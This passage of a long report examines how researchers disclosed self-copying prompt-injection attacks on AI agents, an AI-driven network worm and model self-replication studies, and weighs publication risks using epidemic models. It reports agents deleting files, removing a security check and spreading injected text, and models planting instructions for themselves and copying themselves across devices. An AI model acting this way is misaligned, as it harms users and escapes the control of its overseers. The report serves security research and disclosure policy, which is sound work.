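In one simulation, an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file, and in another, an agent removed a security check from software. But Cross points out that OpenAI's examples show only one agent reproducing the injection. The AgentWorm tests also showed a second agent receiving the copy and passing it on. OpenAI showed that a model could take the essential step in an outbreak, but did not measure whether an outbreak would follow.

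The company said it published the finding because this type of attack was new. It waited exactly 90 days after the discovery on 27 June. Project Zero's deadline is also 90 days, but the match may be a coincidence. Neither Cross nor CBINEWS gives a reason for the delay.

OpenAI could use those months to work on its own models, without needing to persuade another company that the problem was real. It says training against GPT-Red's attacks cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures sixfold on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, though that test does not measure self-copying. After the June discovery, OpenAI made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals so that later models would be trained against such attacks. CBINEWS quotes the company as expecting its future models to resist them better. It is less clear how well the models in use on 25 September resisted them.

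OpenAI published the exact wording of some of its examples, and publishing a self-copying prompt releases the attack itself. The risk was probably small, because the examples were synthetic and written for particular simulated tasks, but OpenAI could have described the results without them. Other companies' agents may also be vulnerable to similar text, and OpenAI can't retrain those agents.

OpenAI was more careful with GPT-Red itself. In July, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company considered GPT-Red too effective to release. Published attacks become less useful to attackers as models learn to resist them, but a model that finds attacks can keep producing new ones. Zha and Wang similarly withheld their scripts, though unlike OpenAI they. released no attack text.

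Nobody outside OpenAI could have required it to publish this report. In September 2026, after its agents had misbehaved on the public internet, the company admitted that the industry lacked standards for deciding when and how to share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns*. It promised a framework within weeks. The framework, which the programmer Simon Willison later discussed, came with six reports of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. In one, models in training had planted instructions for themselves in the summaries they write when they run out of working memory. A voluntary framework is better than silence, but OpenAI still chooses which findings to report.

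### Why similar findings led to different choices

The severity of the attack explains some of the difference in what researchers released. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a fairly weak attack and released the most. But AgentWorm and the attack in Zha and Wang's paper were both serious, because both spread between agents on software that people use, and yet one team named its main target while the other concealed all three of its targets.

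A better explanation is whether users could already protect themselves. OpenClaw's operators could turn on the sandbox, but only if they knew OpenClaw was affected, so naming it was useful. Users of Zha and Wang's three frameworks had to wait for maintainers to build new protections. Anyone could add the warning that stopped the mind viruses. Morris II doesn't fit the pattern, since nobody had a reliable defence against prompt injection in 2024. But it was at least likely to have few real targets, because agents that read and send email on their own were still rare.

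OpenAI's position was different because it could repair the affected models itself and decide when to start the repair and when to publish. University researchers control only when they publish. If the vendor does not respond, they must either publish an attack that still works or leave users unaware of it.

This explanation is an inference from what the groups did, and five cases are too few to confirm it. The groups gave narrower reasons. The Morris II team wanted to raise awareness, OpenAI cited novelty, and Zhang and colleagues argued against keeping defenders uninformed. These reasons support announcing an attack, but they don't settle whether to release its wording or code. Zha and Wang came closest to justifying each decision separately, by listing what they withheld and when they would release it.

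Academic publishing norms may also have influenced what researchers released. Computer scientists expect a paper to come with materials that let others repeat the work, and Zhang and colleagues describe their release in those terms. A team that wants to withhold code may worry that reviewers will rate the paper lower, though none of the groups mentions such pressure.

### Whether the warnings changed anything

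There is little evidence that telling vendors led to repairs. OpenAI replied to the Morris II team with a general statement about work in progress. Zhang and colleagues mention no reply from OpenClaw in their account of the disclosure and treat its repairs as still to come. Zha and Wang thank maintainers for their feedback, so some did respond, but the paper does not report a finished repair. The most specific change in any of these cases is the new goal in OpenAI's training, which OpenAI added in response to its own discovery.

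Some vendors may have acted without announcing it. Outsiders could check OpenClaw, because its code is public and they know which setting to look for. They can't check Zha and Wang's three frameworks this way until somebody names them. Even then, they would need the withheld attack text to test whether a repair stops the original attack.

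## AI-driven worms that spread between machines: what researchers withheld

An AI-driven worm breaks into ordinary computers through flaws in many companies' products and runs on a model that anyone can download. No one can therefore protect many users from it by changing a default setting, as the developers of an agent platform can with a self-copying prompt. Guan and colleagues posted the best-known study of such a worm on 2 June 2026 and explained what they had withheld, and why, before the paper's introduction.

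### Fifteen runs on a closed network

The team, led by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto, tested whether a small AI model could steer a worm across different kinds of machines. They built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows systems and simpler internet-connected devices, all with weaknesses common in real companies. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

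In an average run, the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated (roughly administrator-level) access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most.

Guan and colleagues also state that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, which seems to be a mistake. The worm took over 23.1 of 33 hosts, or 70 percent. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities gives the higher figure. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reported in *Fortune* that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines, while The Hacker News interpreted the figure as a share of the hosts the worm actively targeted. The error is small and doesn't affect the number of copies, but readers can catch it only because the team published the counts as well as the percentages.

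The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, so the number of infected machines doubled about every day and a half. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. At the Toronto worm's pace, administrators would have days to respond, but it may have spread faster at first, because a network of 33 machines soon runs short of new targets. The worm also needs at least one fairly powerful computer to run its model, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* story that broke the news. From that computer, it can attack weaker machines, such as laptops, printers and cameras.

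### Features the team left unbuilt

Guan and colleagues made some of their decisions about misuse before they had anything to publish. They avoided making the worm harder to detect unless that was necessary to show that the threat was credible. The worm does not hide traces of its activity or try to limit its network traffic, and it has no tools for doing either. The researchers also built in features to contain its spread, and they ran it only on a virtual network whose underlying software blocked it from reaching anything outside.

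Leaving a feature out is more reliable than keeping it secret, because nobody can leak or steal something that doesn't exist. A thief who copied the team's files would get a working worm, but one that is easy to notice. The researchers were concerned enough about theft to ask university officials to help defend their equipment.

### Notice to the university and the government

Before releasing the paper, the researchers asked several university offices for guidance and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They write that these conversations shaped their containment, the review before publication, their plans for sharing the code and what they chose to publish. They also invited other governments to contact them.

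This consultation seems to have begun earlier than the one over the H5N1 papers, which the American biosecurity board saw only as manuscripts. The Toronto researchers alerted officials to the sensitivity of the experiments as well as the paper. But their disclosure statement doesn't name the offices or government bodies involved, or record whether anyone asked for a change or could have stopped publication. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the consultation was more than a courtesy.

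The statement lists no notice to any company. That is understandable in the case of the companies whose software the worm attacked, since it exploited flaws that were already public. The case for warning the developer of the open-weight model was stronger. The developer could not have recalled the model, but a private warning would have given it a good reason to test the next one more carefully.

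### What the paper leaves out

The researchers mainly removed the structure that organises the agent's reasoning and the tools the agent can use from the public version. They also cut details that readers don't need, such as some of the machine names. For each cut, they considered how much it would hinder other researchers from understanding the threat. The team keeps the source code, the agent's settings and the experimental data under the university's oversight. Scientific American reported that the team also did not disclose which AI model it used.

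Withholding the data prevents readers from fully verifying the 73.8 percent figure. They can redo the division, but they can't check the records to confirm that the worm reached 20.4 hosts. They have to trust the team or the peer reviewers, who were still assessing the paper when it came out.

The public version still describes the worm's general architecture, names the known flaws it exploited, and discusses why small models had done badly in earlier tests but this one did not. That discussion helps anyone who has to judge how dangerous a new model is, but it is probably also the most useful part for an attacker. It would have been hard to cut without making the result less believable.

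Guan and colleagues say they aimed to make the evidence credible enough for scientific scrutiny while limiting what would materially help someone misuse it. They argue that society needs the evidence because two older protections no longer apply. Attackers used to pay for skilled labour to tailor an attack to each target, but this worm tailors its own attacks using stolen computing power, so each new victim costs the attacker nothing. AI companies also can't stop the worm the way they would stop a criminal using their service, by cutting off access, because its model runs on captured machines. They concluded that the benefits of doing and publishing the research outweigh its risks.

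The argument for withholding the code is that a criminal would have to add little to it to use it. The MIT team kept the source of the 1988 worm private for the same reason. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that, in 2017, WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that modest changes to their code could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. WannaCry, for instance, contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours.

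### Two promises, and the months since June

The team promised to let vetted researchers request the worm's code for defensive work if they accepted terms of use. The university was still setting up the request process in June. The team also promised to release its test environment and an account of its containment practices to everyone "upon publication", which presumably means publication in a journal or at a conference, since the paper was already online.

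The promised test environment will be of limited use for trying out defences until outsiders can get vetted access to the worm's code. Without it, they would have to build another worm, which the redactions were meant to discourage. The disclosure statement gives no date for either the test environment or vetted access, and it isn't clear whether the university has since opened the code to anyone.

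In September, Papernot called for universities to investigate new AI models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them, according to Pinto (2026), in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*. He described universities as a possible "transparency bridge". Before release is the right time to act on open-weight models, since nobody can recall them afterwards. His proposal would not help with the model his own team used, which people can already download.

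### A useful warning or an exaggerated one?

Several outside experts welcomed the paper. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who reviewed it but did not work on it, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures sooner. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a non-profit that studies AI security, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely in April. His reason was that the Toronto team had used an ordinary model that anyone can obtain.

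Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, defended doing the research. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026), he said academics should study a real threat in a controlled environment before malicious actors build it.

Others found the result unsurprising. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, called the worm a confirmation rather than a breakthrough. Daniel dos Santos, head of research at the security firm Forescout, told CSO that many freely available models were already good enough to find and exploit flaws with the right software around them, and that the Toronto work extended this to worms that adapt as they spread. His team had also seen criminals discussing such advances on underground forums. This is some evidence for the Toronto researchers' view that silence would not have kept the idea from attackers,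 but it doesn't show that those criminals could have built the worm.

The sceptics mostly accepted the finding but questioned how far it applied. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, pointed out to Live Science that the test network was full of deliberately vulnerable machines and had no active defences. He thought even basic monitoring could pick up some of the worm's activity. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told Goldman that a worm carrying its own AI model has to move very large files around a network, which is unusual enough for defenders to notice. He expected the defenders' advantage to shrink as models get smaller. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, added that AI systems are clumsy and do odd things that can set off alarms.

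These are good reasons to doubt that the worm would have reached 20 of 33 machines in a well-run company, but the point about monitoring is weaker than it looks. The worm was easy to detect partly because the researchers chose, for safety, not to make it stealthy, and a criminal would not hold back in that way. Leaving out stealth also meant the researchers couldn't test whether a small model can stay hidden while it does all this. Nobody has shown that it can, so the paper can't be used to claim that monitoring would fail.

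Experts also disagreed about patching, though less than their quotations suggest. Tom Vazdar, a professor at the Open Institute of Technology, said that "you can't patch your way out of it", because the worm tries another flaw when one is closed. Hutchins recommended prompt patching, strong passwords and a second login step, as for any other attack. A single patch blocked WannaCry's method of entry but would not stop this worm. Patching most of a network's known flaws would still leave the worm with far fewer ways in.

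None of the outside experts quoted by *Fortune*, Live Science, Scientific American and the *New York Times* complained that the paper revealed too much, but Hutchins objected to the publicity. He said the phrase "could potentially target almost any device" was "technically correct and emotionally misleading", since any device with vulnerable software has always been a possible target. The University of Toronto's own announcement went a little further in its headline, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. The researchers edited the paper with great care to limit what it might teach an attacker, but most people learned of the finding through headlines, which risked exaggerating it.

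### Anthropic's test on household devices

The Toronto worm needed a powerful machine. Four months later, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether a model could copy itself across cheap household electronics. The report, dated 12 October, cites the Toronto paper as earlier work and warns that small models "may be months away" from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

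The warning drew on several experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. (The largest models are thought to have trillions of parameters.) In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day, which a single complicated task might use up.

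The third experiment tested replication on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

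The researchers were open about the limits of this work, and the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the main ones. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the success rate is an upper bound on the real-world rate. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The researchers also describe their forecast as a rough estimate.

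Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, cited much the same facts in criticizing the researchers. He wrote that their own software had started the AI programs, and that they had explicitly told the programs to spread and left the machines open. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate the headline's claim. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter for the technology site The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the report as a reminder to watch for when models become capable of this.

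Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not show a model sustaining itself on household devices. The Toronto worm, which ran its model on machines it had captured, is better evidence of self-replication than anything in Anthropic's report. But Kurtzer's complaint that the programs were told to spread matters less to the question of publication, because a criminal would tell them to spread too. Nicolas Papernot, who was not surprised by the warning, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, that the report's contribution was to show several cheap devices working together to run a model that would otherwise need one powerful machine.

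The study was also safer to publish because it included no break-in. Its test machines had no login, so it doesn't show how to get into a machine that has one, whether or not Zhou and Freeman designed it with that in mind. But the omission gave critics their best argument, as the Toronto worm's lack of stealth had.

Press coverage again varied in how much of this it reported. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) mentioned in its summary that the tests were simplified and some security steps had been removed. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) opened with a warning that worms could soon "infest" readers' homes.

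### Palisade's open release

Unlike the Toronto team, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had put the code for their study of self-replicating models online in May. In that study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, well ahead of the best open-weight model.

| | Palisade, May 2026 | Toronto, June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Deliberately vulnerable servers | 33 mixed machines with common weaknesses | Eight imitation Android devices with no login |
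| Success rates | Published | Published | Published |
| Models tested | Named | Undisclosed | Named |
| Attack code | Online | Restricted to the team, with vetted access planned | Unclear |
| Test environment | Set-up scripts online | Promised on publication | Described, but unclear whether released |

Anyone can rerun Palisade's tests, including on models that come out later, which matters because the result changes so quickly. The Toronto team can't offer this yet. Attackers also have Palisade's code, but if it works only against servers like the ones in the study, it helps them less than the Toronto worm would, because the Toronto researchers designed theirs to work out its own attack on each machine it reached.

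Palisade's release probably does not make the Toronto redactions pointless. Anthropic found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could not yet complete its replication test, while the Toronto team's worm spread through most of a network using a model small enough for a single graphics processor. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to the software around their model, and they withheld that software. The two tests differ in other ways, and since the Toronto model has not been publicly named, nobody outside the team can compare its size with the models that failed. But if the software explains the different results, the team withheld the part that a criminal with a downloaded model would most need.

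Hiding the model's name is harder to defend, because many people can guess the likely candidates and newer models will soon replace whichever one it was. Zhou and Freeman named GLM-5.2, which lets its developer respond and other researchers check the claim. Outsiders have particular reason to check this claim because Anthropic's report warns about downloadable models, which compete with the models that Anthropic keeps on its own servers and sells access to.

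## Judging whether a release helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing an attack makes people safer if having the information sooner helps defenders prevent more harm than it helps attackers cause. In its final test, the H5N1 board mainly considered the attackers' side, asking whether someone could directly misuse the papers in the near term.

If criminals would have built the same attack a month later anyway, publishing it gives them one extra month of use, but if they would never have built it, everything they do with it is a result of publication. Likewise, defenders gain little from a warning about something they were about to discover.

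### How soon others would find the attack

Commey (2026) makes this comparison with a small mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The paper is about releasing AI models, but the reasoning also applies to attacks. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute for the withheld material at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). This is also how much a release adds at that point, because a group that already has a substitute gains nothing.

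Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Without a release, those rates mean that 61 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute after a year. A release takes both groups to 100 percent, so defenders gain more than skilled attackers. But opportunists who could never have found the attack themselves gain the most. Withholding can therefore delay defenders more than it delays skilled attackers and still be worthwhile, because it stops the opportunists.

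Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey doesn't claim that the model settles the argument. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each of four release policies came out best in some of them.

Rediscovery may be getting faster. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which delayed disclosure favours defenders. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before attackers find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit. AI is weakening all three. According to figures from Britain's AI Security Institute, cited by Commey, leading open-weight models in July 2026 performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An attack that only the best closed model can devise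 in spring may therefore be possible with a downloadable model by autumn, though doing well on a test is easier than carrying out a real attack.

Slow repairs also give other people more time to find the same flaw, as *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out in a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers. This is a problem for prompt injection, because secrecy matters most for attacks without a good fix, and those attacks must also stay secret longest.

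### Shevlane and Dafoe's account

The standard account of when publishing helps defenders came out of a debate over GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions for several months because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers could easily build their own model and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to prove that the model was easy to reproduce.

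In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that both sides had borrowed from an unusually favourable case. In their account, publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

The form of a release determines whom it helps. A new idea mostly helps experts who were close to having it themselves, while finished code or a complete self-copying prompt helps people who could not have written it.

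To judge how much a release helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would already have known what it discloses, how many more people would start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. For software flaws, the answers to the last two questions favor defenders, because a patch can remove a flaw completely and reach users automatically.

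In most other fields, defenders find it harder to respond to a published attack. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. Owners had no cheap remedy because they would have had to replace their locks by hand, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Oil facilities had no cheap, effective protection against drones, which can approach from many directions. Some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted decades of vaccine research. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

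Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, for example, and criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone.

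That reason only partly applies to self-propagating attacks. Developers can repair AI agents, though seldom completely, so these attacks fall between an ordinary software flaw and the master key. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) makes the traditional case that fixing a flaw protects people better than hiding it. This is hard to dispute when a fix exists, but it helps little in deciding what to publish before there is one.

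Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for researchers because they could all agree to hold something back, and without it each team could justify publishing by pointing to the others. Criminals won't join any such agreement, so the chance that they will discover the attack on their own still matters when deciding whether to publish.

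### Evidence from software since then

The best evidence that publication helps attackers comes from flaws that some of them already knew about. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 such flaws. Attackers had secretly exploited them for 312 days on average, so keeping quiet had not protected the victims. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Eighteen flaws is a small sample, and many of the later attacks may have hit machines that their owners had already patched. Still, the fact that a few attackers already know how to carry out an attack is a weak reason to publish it for all of them.

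Project Glasswing gave some large American companies early access to an Anthropic model, which made it possible to test whether a head start helps defenders. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these companies mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not obtain the model. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent.

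The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because the total grew, while the number exploited did not change. The more useful result is that the extra disclosures did not lead to more exploitation. Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not whether users installed them. The comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic chose the companies and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

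Landolt and colleagues also favour a head start, based on a mathematical model in which an attacker and a defender race to exploit or patch the same flaws. Giving both sides better AI at the same time made attacks more frequent and barely helped the defender. Giving it to the defender first made attacks about a fifth less frequent. The defender needs the extra time because patching takes more steps than exploiting, including testing the patch and waiting for users to install it. Software companies take about 63 days on average to repair a flaw. The best head start in the main example was 168 days, but that figure isn't a recommendation for embargoes, because the success rates came from an AI model playing a panel of experts and the result also depends on an assumed penalty for delay.

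Both studies are about giving defenders better tools, but a researcher with a new attack has to decide who gets the attack itself. Public records are not yet good enough to study that decision directly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7 percent of them. None of the records included the date the vendor first received a report, so nobody can use them to calculate how much of a head start private notice gave.

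Withholding code also delays defenders who have to rebuild an attack before they can test against it. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) sampled peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that 36 percent came without usable code.

### Why spread changes the calculation

Repairing one system against a self-propagating attack also protects every system it would have infected, directly or through others. The number of systems with a fix on the day of publication therefore matters much more than it does for an attack that does not spread, where each repair prevents harm to roughly one system.

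Suppose that each infected system would infect R others if nobody had a fix. If a share p of systems has a fix that works with probability e, a fraction ep of those infections fail. The effective reproduction number is then

R(1 − ep)

and the outbreak dies out if this is below 1. Rearranging gives the share of systems that need the fix, which must be more than (1 − 1/R)/e.

In a hypothetical attack with R = 4 and e = 0.9, the share of systems that needs the fix to stop the spread is 0.75/0.9, or about 83 percent. If the fix works only 70 percent of the time, even full coverage leaves the effective R at 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the attack keeps spreading.

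Epidemiologists use the same formula for vaccines. Masterson, Lobel and colleagues (2018), in *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target*, used the same two values for Ebola and also got 83 percent. They judged this coverage unachievable and recommended concentrating vaccination on health workers and patients' contacts.

The simplest epidemic model also predicts P, the share of a population eventually infected if nobody intervenes. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gives the equation P = 1 − exp(−RP). The table applies it to the systems that the fix fails to protect, again starting from R = 4. This calculation assumes that every system is equally likely to contact every other, that the fix protects a system either permanently or not at all, and that no system is infected twice.

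| Systems with the fix | Effective R, fix works 90% of the time | All systems eventually infected | Effective R, fix works 70% of the time | All systems eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% | 4 | 98% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 46% | 2.6 | 59% |
| 80% | 1.12 | 6% | 1.76 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.76 | Dies out | 1.48 | 21% |
| 100% | 0.4 | Dies out | 1.2 | 9% |

With the better fix, raising coverage from 50 to 80 percent cuts the infected share from 46 to 6 percent. If an attacker had to target every system separately, the same change would cut the share from 55 to 28 percent. An embargo that lasts until most systems are repaired can therefore prevent far more harm than one that ends when only half are. Even when the effective R is below 1, an attacker can start many small outbreaks. At an effective R of 0.76, each one reaches about four systems on average.

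The weaker fix leaves R above 1 even if every user adopts it. Developers need a better fix or a way to reduce contact between agents, such as limiting the messages an agent can send without permission. In the 70 percent example with full coverage, cutting contacts by a fifth lowers R from 1.2 to 0.96.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each contact as a single chance of infection, but an agent may encounter the same planted text several times. If a fix blocks 90 percent of attempts and each contact involves three independent attempts, it blocks all three in only 73 percent of contacts. Even if every agent had the fix, R would fall from 4 to only about 1.08. A company that reports how often its agent resists a single attempt may therefore be overstating the protection.

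In real networks, a few systems also have far more contacts than the rest. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, found that some very uneven networks have no outbreak threshold, so even a weakly infectious attack can persist. A follow-up paper, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, adds that such an infection would reach only a tiny share of systems, which fits the record of ordinary computer viruses. AI agents that share a forum can create an extreme version of this problem. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, calculates that if every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model it considered passes the outbreak threshold once there are more than ten agents.

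Unevenness can also help defenders, because they can protect the busiest systems first. *Comparing the impact of vaccination strategies on the spread of COVID-19* simulated an epidemic with R = 2 and a 90 percent effective vaccine, for which the simple formula gives a herd immunity threshold of 56 percent. In the simulation, the threshold was 48 percent under the best strategy, 61 percent if people received the vaccine at random, and 89 percent if the oldest went first. Someone with limited time to warn operators should probably start with those whose agents send the most messages.

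Attacks also change, which lowers e. *The herd-immunity threshold must be updated for multi-vaccine strategies and multiple variants* explains that epidemiologists have to recalculate their thresholds when new variants of a virus appear. Rewording a published prompt has the same effect as a new variant. Tests of defences often don't account for such changes. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model, while people expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt.

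The largest gap is that nobody has measured R for agents in ordinary use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates it inside experiments, where it fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. Zhang and colleagues projected values of 21 to 32 for AgentWorm, but they assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that owners clean up only 5 percent of infected agents in that time. At a 63 percent success rate, their formula gives about 28, but it would give about 2 if owners cleaned up half the infected agents per cycle. To stop the spread when R is 28, a fix would have to work more than 96 percent of the time on every agent. When R is 2, a perfect fix on just over half of the agents would be enough. A single value of R cited to justify publishing or withholding therefore mostly reflects assumptions.

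### Vaccines and updates

In biology, protection reaches people slowly. A vaccine can take months or longer to develop, and people then have to obtain and accept it. Early demand for COVID-19 vaccines exceeded supply, as Vegvari and colleagues note. In an Ebola trial that Masterson and colleagues describe, 34 percent of patients' contacts refused the vaccine, and only about half received it. Publishing the details of a dangerous virus therefore helps defenders slowly, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biosecurity already favours attackers and that AI may add to their advantage.

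A company that runs an AI service can raise p for that service from zero to 100 percent with a single update, which no vaccination campaign can do.

Other differences favour the attacker. People who recover from an infection often have some immunity, which slows an epidemic, but an agent whose owner has only deleted the planted text can be infected again. In Zhang and colleagues' projection, the infection therefore settles at a steady level instead of dying out. A worm can also spread much faster than any disease, as Slammer did, leaving no time to prepare a fix after an outbreak begins.

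Open-weight models limit what a central update can achieve. Suppose 30 percent of agents run on downloaded copies that never receive the fix. Even if every hosted service updates at once, only 70 percent of agents get the fix, and with R = 4 and e = 0.9 the effective reproduction number is still about 1.5. With these values of R and e, the attack can keep spreading whenever more than about 17 percent of agents lack the fix. The threshold could be lower if agents running on downloaded models mostly exchange messages with each other.

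## Withholding details and sharing them with vetted researchers

When too few systems can get a fix, researchers can still announce an attack but withhold the details a reader would need to carry it out. They then have to convince readers who can't see those details, and defenders who need the details must have a way to request them. The biosecurity board recommended this arrangement for the H5N1 papers in 2011 but gave it up, partly because nobody had set up a way to share the withheld details.

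### What readers can check without the attack

The finding, the measurements and the defences are usually safe to publish, but the working code is both the most dangerous part and the best evidence. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains why code is such good evidence in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), which discusses attacks that Anthropic's AI found against encryption methods. If an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code so that anyone can confirm that it works. A claim to have sped up an attack that is still too slow to run is much harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts must make sure that it proves the right statement.

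For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model took a week to speed up an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident the result was correct.

Outsiders can sometimes verify a secret attack by its results. Suppose a team claims it can forge digital signatures, which show who sent a message. A sceptic could publish a new public key and ask the team to forge a signature for a message the sceptic chooses. A valid signature would support the claim and reveal almost nothing about the method.

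A log of infected machines doesn't prove that a worm works, because the researchers could have invented it. The closest they can come to proof without sharing the worm is to have an outside reviewer design the test network and watch them run the attack on it. The reviewer could count infections and change the conditions.

If authors released the outcome of every trial, with the settings and the number of attempts, but not the attack itself, other readers could check more than they usually can. The Toronto team withheld its experimental data along with its code, so outsiders cannot check its worm results this way.

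Even then, outsiders cannot test the attack on a newer model or check whether a bug in the authors' software inflated the success rate. Partly redacting a self-copying prompt is also risky, because the remaining text is close to a template. Describing what the prompt achieved protects people better than printing an edited version.

### How quickly others fill in the gaps

Redacting a paper protects people only until somebody works out the missing details. Nobody appears to have measured how long skilled people or AI models take to rebuild a redacted attack. The closest evidence comes from HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

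Mathematicians had already proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry would permit an attack, but they left open whether this was possible for HAWK. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding such a symmetry. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one and built a working attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

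This was harder in one respect than rebuilding a redacted attack, because nobody knew that the missing piece existed. Knowing that an attack exists can matter a great deal. When Anthropic first set Claude to work on AES, it gave up because it had concluded that no improvement was possible, and it made progress only after a researcher urged it to keep looking. Anyone who reads a redacted paper already knows that the attack works. Publishing even the bare finding therefore gives attackers some help, but defenders need it too much for researchers to keep it secret.

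The HAWK case is only roughly comparable to attacks on AI systems. The model could check its own work on HAWK because a mathematical attack either recovers the key or doesn't. Rebuilding a worm takes a lot of engineering and a network to test it on. A self-copying prompt is far shorter than a worm's program and probably easier to rebuild, but no one has shown how much easier.

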